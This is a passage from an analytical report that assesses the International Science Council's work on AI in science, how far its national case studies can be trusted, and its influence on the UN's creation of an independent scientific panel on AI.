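By late 2026 the project's main visible products were the second and third editions and the later workshops. The ISC had also planned a series of more technical papers for March 2025. The environmental primer of October 2025 looks like one of them, though the ISC doesn't say whether the Canadian grant paid for it. The editions also came out later than planned. The ISC's 2024 timetable scheduled the second for November 2024 and the third for June 2025.

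The ISC also hoped to create networks among people planning for AI in science, and the workshops must have introduced some of them to each other. But the ISC names no country in its summary of the third edition that changed its plans because of the project, and the number of papers and meetings doesn't show whether any did.

### How far to trust the case studies

An insider can explain which documents matter, which ministry is in charge and what people in the system complain about. Much of this is hard to find from abroad, particularly for countries such as Benin or Uzbekistan. The Brazilian and Chilean studies are the most convincing because they criticise their own countries' research systems in detail.

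Other authors had more reason to avoid criticism. Benin's digital ministry wrote the study of Benin's digital strategy. The Chinese study describes programmes and achievements but lists no challenges, and one of its two authors works for the China Association for Science and Technology, which helps fund the ISC. Hanyurwimfura is acting director of the Rwandan centre that hosts an AI laboratory set up with money from IDRC, the Canadian funder that also supports the publication praising the laboratory. These ties don't make the facts wrong, but the studies aren't independent evaluations.

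The ISC's internal review also missed some mistakes. Hanyurwimfura writes that Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023, but later calls it "forthcoming". Forbes and colleagues date Singapore's framework for generative AI to 2024 in one place and 2019 in another.

Several web links in the references of both studies carry a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT. Neither study mentions using it, although the publication containing both studies criticises countries for having so few standards on disclosing the use of AI. The tags don't show that ChatGPT wrote any of the text, and using it to look for sources is fairly ordinary.

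The collection most lacks a check on whether governments did what they announced. Ferenczy (2025), in *Hungary and AI*, attempted one for a single country, using strategy documents, public financial records and interviews with two senior figures. He estimated AI-related public investment at €4.65 billion, but found open financial data for only half of the 22 goals he examined, and three projects made up 98% of the documented funding. The ISC's summary of Hungary mentions new grant schemes and dedicated funding for national laboratories, which may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how concentrated the money is.

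### What has aged

The most outdated claim, from the 2023 literature review that the ISC reprinted unchanged in 2026, is that AI tends to produce "normative results rather than groundbreaking insights" because it draws on existing knowledge and opinion. AI systems now produce original research, most clearly in mathematics, so a country that planned on this assumption would underestimate what its scientists could do with them.

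The list of issues also mostly treats AI as a tool that scientists use for particular tasks. It calls for researchers to explain how they used AI. That is still useful, but when an AI agent has done most of the analysis, what the human checked matters more. The updated Australian study is closer to current practice. It describes a platform being built by the national science agency, on which AI agents help with everything from forming hypotheses to analysing results.

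Some of the training also looks dated. Uzbekistan reported teaching 587,000 people the basics of programming, a skill that is less useful now that AI writes so much code. According to its 2024 case study, the country had too few AI research projects. The ISC later emphasized teaching scientists to verify AI's output, which remains more useful.

The warning about computing power has become more important. When AI was mainly an aid to analysis, a university without the computing power to use it worked more slowly. If AI agents carry out a large part of the research, that university will be more like one with too few researchers.

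In 2024 the ISC first called for AI's effect on scientific jobs to be monitored, and in 2026 it was still asking countries to set up ways of tracking careers. It also admitted that it was still unclear how AI was reshaping research funding, data standards and scientific outputs, all of which it had set out to investigate. Countries that start measuring now will have no record of their research systems before AI took over part of the work.

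## What did the ISC ask of the United Nations, and what came of it?

The ISC asked the UN to give scientists a regular part in its decisions, above all in the General Assembly. Very little of this campaign concerned AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which fits the ISC's general aims, but the proposal came from the Secretary-General's advisers on AI. The ISC's submissions on the Pact for the Future, which were its main requests of the period, did not ask for such a body.

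### How the ISC gets a hearing

In 2021 the ISC's members adopted a strategy for the UN with 13 recommendations. In a review at the end of 2024, the ISC claimed "major progress" on all of them. This overstates its progress on at least one, which was to seek permanent observer status at the General Assembly. That status would let the ISC attend meetings and usually speak there, but not vote. By 2024 the ISC was calling observer status a "potential long-term goal".

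For now, the ISC relies on other means of access to the UN. With the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, it coordinates the group that represents scientists and engineers in UN talks on sustainable development, which lets it deliver statements, submit papers and bring scientists into meetings they could not otherwise attend. It appointed a liaison officer in New York in 2023. According to its annual report, its leaders held about 25 meetings there in 2025 with diplomats, UN officials and partner organisations.

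Together with UNESCO, the ISC also provides the secretariat for the Group of Friends on Science for Action, an informal group of member states formed in 2023 and co-chaired by Belgium, India and South Africa. The ISC says it inspired the group. By the end of 2024 the group had held two official meetings, and representatives of more than 40 states had attended its briefings. The group is probably the ISC's most valuable connection, because member states decide what goes into a UN agreement and the ISC can only make suggestions.

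The 2021 strategy also called for reviving the Secretary-General's scientific advisory board. António Guterres appointed a new board in September 2023, made up of seven independent scientists and six chief scientists from UN agencies, and the ISC joined the network of institutions that supports it. That led to the ISC's most direct known UN work on AI. In its *Call for nominations of experts and resources* (2024), the ISC looked for specialists to help the board with five subjects, from deep-sea mining to "artificial intelligence verification". The specialists would write briefs of one or two pages and join a discussion planned for March 2025.

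Verification usually means checking that people are following a rule or an agreement. The ISC described it much more broadly, as ensuring that AI is unbiased, accountable and secure, and also included unequal access to AI. It later reported that it had found experts for the board's discussions and briefs, but did not say whether any of them worked on AI.

### The Pact for the Future

The ISC's main chance to make requests of the United Nations came with the Summit of the Future, which Guterres convened in September 2024 to renew international cooperation. Governments spent months negotiating its main agreement, the Pact for the Future. The ISC's submission, also titled *Pact for the Future* (2023), is dated 31 December 2023, and the ISC revised it the following February.

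Its text mentions AI once, under peace and security. The ISC described AI and synthetic biology as technologies with "limited oversight", serious potential for misuse and large potential benefits, citing its own 2023 discussion paper. It wanted the Pact to stress the importance of having scientists assess what new technologies mean for peace and security. This modest request did not include an institution, a timetable or funding.

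The ISC was far more specific about the General Assembly. It wanted a permanent arrangement for bringing evidence to delegates at every stage of a decision, and listed six options for the UN as a whole:

- a regular forum for scientists and policymakers during the Assembly's high-level meetings, with regional events alongside;
- principles for how national delegations should consult experts before they arrive;
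- more expert briefings in the Assembly and the Economic and Social Council;
- a list of policy priorities before each Assembly session, with a call for scientific evidence on them;
- networks of existing bodies that would recommend action, for instance on risks to the Earth system;
- better use of evidence at the yearly forum on the Sustainable Development Goals.

The ISC said experts had drawn on "large bodies of evidence" to produce such options. Three of the six came from a briefing that Espey and Casarin had written for the Group of Friends, with input from the ISC. Advocates often cite work they contributed to, but such work is weaker support than "large bodies of evidence" suggests.

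After the negotiators circulated a first draft, the ISC sent detailed comments on it (International Science Council, *Pact for the Future*, 2024). It complained that the draft conflated science with technology. The opening section grouped the two with innovation as things to harness, and the ISC wanted a separate promise of "engaging more systematically with science". Another passage valued links between science and policy only as a way to build trust in science, and the ISC wanted the Pact to add that those links bring evidence into decisions.

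The distinction matters for AI. A government that sees science mainly as a source of technology will ask how to get more AI. If it also sees science as a way of checking claims, it will ask whether a system works and whom it might harm. The ISC did not make this argument, and its comments do not mention AI, even where they deal with the security risks of emerging technologies.

### The Fellows' letter and the 2025 negotiations

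Shortly before the summit, the ISC's Fellows, a group of eminent scientists, published an open letter, the *ISC Fellows Letter to the Scientific Community*. It urges other scientists to make themselves available to governments but asks nothing of the UN. It names the Global Digital Compact once and never mentions AI. Rees and VijayRaghavan, who had called in 2023 for an international study of technological change, both signed it. The letter also calls "STI" (science, technology and innovation) an "essential beacon of hope", although seven months earlier the ISC had objected to grouping the three together.

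The Compact was the part of the Pact that mattered most for AI. The ISC's list of its work for the summit has one item that covers both AI and the Compact, a side event about digital technology and the environment. The ISC also says it helped scientists join UN discussions of AI through the African Group of member states, but gives no details.

Negotiations over the panel began in January 2025. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, organisations could send written views for three weeks that February, and the text then went through a first draft and four revisions by mid-July. It is unclear whether the ISC sent anything. The chapter on global policy in its annual report for 2025 covers oceans, plastics, disasters and biological weapons in some detail but does not mention the panel. It would probably have mentioned any notable ISC role in designing the panel.

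### The UN creates its panel

The idea of a panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Guterres formed in October 2023. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the body proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue in its final report in 2024. A month before the summit, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that the body's interim report had made a similar recommendation and that drafts of the Compact already included a panel.

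The UN chapter of the ISC's 2021–2024 review lists the council's submissions and statements at length, but none is addressed to the Advisory Body.

Governments adopted the Compact in September 2024, committing themselves to creating a panel. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 by consensus. It set up the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all countries discuss AI governance. Neither body has regulatory powers. The panel reports every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military.

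More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Guterres proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes a mix of people from universities, companies, civil society, government and technical organisations. Members serve in a personal capacity and without pay, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. IISD, a Canadian think tank that follows UN negotiations, reported that their terms run until 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

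The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after that meeting. The panel warned in the report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the press release from the United Nations (2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

At the launch, recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the panel the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as global, because Bengio had already led a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which the UK commissioned in 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the EU. That report covered only the risks of the most capable systems, and most of the countries involved were rich.

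The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so delegates had less than a week to study the preliminary report. In *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an article by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), Bengio says that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely determine the speed and direction of AI.

### What the ISC can take credit for

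| What the ISC wanted | What happened | Evidence of its influence |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific advisory board for the Secretary-General | Guterres appointed one in September 2023 | The ISC says it supported the board's return |
| Scientists to assess what AI and other new technologies mean for peace and security | The panel assesses AI, but not its military uses | None known; the Advisory Body proposed the panel |
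| A permanent link between science and the General Assembly | The panel can update the Assembly up to twice a year, on AI only | None known |
| A commitment to evidence-informed decisions in the Pact | The Pact includes one, according to the ISC | Plausible: the Group of Friends pressed for it |
| Permanent observer status | Still a distant goal at the end of 2024 | Not applicable |

The ISC's requests and the panel's mandate overlap least on AI itself. The ISC raised AI only in connection with peace and security, and the mandate excludes the military side of that subject. The panel could still study non-military topics such as criminal hacking or disinformation.

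The ISC claims more than this table supports. In its 2021–2024 review, it wrote that its submissions "ensured" that the Pact recognised science as essential, with dedicated chapters on science, technology and digital cooperation. But the ISC organised its December 2023 submission by the Pact's planned chapters, and the third was already called "Science, technology and innovation and digital cooperation". That submission can't have put the chapter there, though earlier lobbying may have helped. The ISC's claim about the Group of Friends is easier to believe, because the group's members took part in the negotiations. Comparing the ISC's proposed wording with the adopted text would be a better test, but the review contains no such comparison.

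There is no sign that the ISC chose any of the panel's members. Candidates applied as individuals, and the UN considered nominations from member states. The ISC tends to publicise its successful nominees, as it has for UN assessments of the environment and biodiversity. Its annual report for 2025 names none for the AI panel, but the appointments came after the period the report covers.

The UN describes no role for the ISC in the panel's work either. However, two people whom the ISC consulted about its framework hold central posts. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates its secretariat. These contacts may help the ISC present its views, since the panel can consult outside experts informally, but they do not show that the ISC influenced the panel.

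### The ISC as host of a separate report

Some outside experts thought the ISC might do more than advise. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought specialists together to discuss how the world should assess AI's risks. In the paper that followed, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to all governments at once. They recommended that the UN produce a broad report on AI, with governments closely involved, and that independent scientists write a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced systems.

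The second report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates: the ISC, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes that several governments were setting up. They stressed that the ratings were relative and only a first indication.

| Criterion | ISC | OECD | Safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (money, expertise, connections, experience) | Uncertain | Strong | Uncertain |
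| Independence from any one government, company or viewpoint | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Robustness against political and commercial disputes | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
| Global inclusiveness | Strong | Mixed | Weak |

The ISC did well because of its worldwide membership and its distance from governments, the reasons it usually gives. Its members include scientific organisations in China, a country that belonged to neither the OECD nor the network of institutes.

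The main doubt was about funding. Pouget and colleagues thought the ISC would need outside money for a project of this size, and that relying on project grants could make it sensitive to its funders' wishes. They suggested a mix of government and philanthropic funding. Members' dues could not easily cover the cost, since they already pay for other work.

They also doubted that the ISC could deal with AI companies from as strong a position as a government body could. This may be the harder problem, because much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it, and a scientific association has little to offer or threaten them with. The paper also proposes that trusted intermediaries collect companies' data, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists, which would help regardless of who hosted the report.

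The paper does not mention that the ISC had decided only a few months earlier not to run its own assessment. The ISC's 2025 annual report describes no move towards hosting one.

### How close should governments be?

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN's report to resemble those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line. Officials who have argued over a text are more likely to accept it and use it at home. But each cycle takes five to seven years, and politics may soften the findings. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The separate yearly report was meant to make up for both the slow cycle and the political influence.

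They warned against having scientists alone run a broad process under the UN's name. The resulting report might include too little about the gravest risks and still lack the authority that comes from governments' involvement.

The UN created something fairly close to that. The panel covers all non-military AI, reports every year and does not submit its findings for UN approval. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, explains how this came about in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). The bloc wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any route for government influence.

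Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States, and Oweke doubts that the safeguards will hold.

Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. They did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on several agencies. The UN now says this office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, so governments got only part of what they wanted.

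Oweke also criticises the resolution as vague. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have an assembly of member states that sets rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, and the resolution doesn't specify how the panel should set its rules. The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and these briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the reports.

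For AI, independence seems the better choice. A report that took five years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used, and line-by-line approval would be very hard to complete within a yearly cycle. The drawback is that developing countries lost the argument over the panel's design, and their governments have less reason to treat its findings as their own. One remedy would be to let governments propose the questions while scientists control the answers. Pouget and colleagues suggested a limited role of this kind for governments in the separate report. The ISC's idea of a list of priorities before each Assembly session, with a call for evidence, would work similarly.
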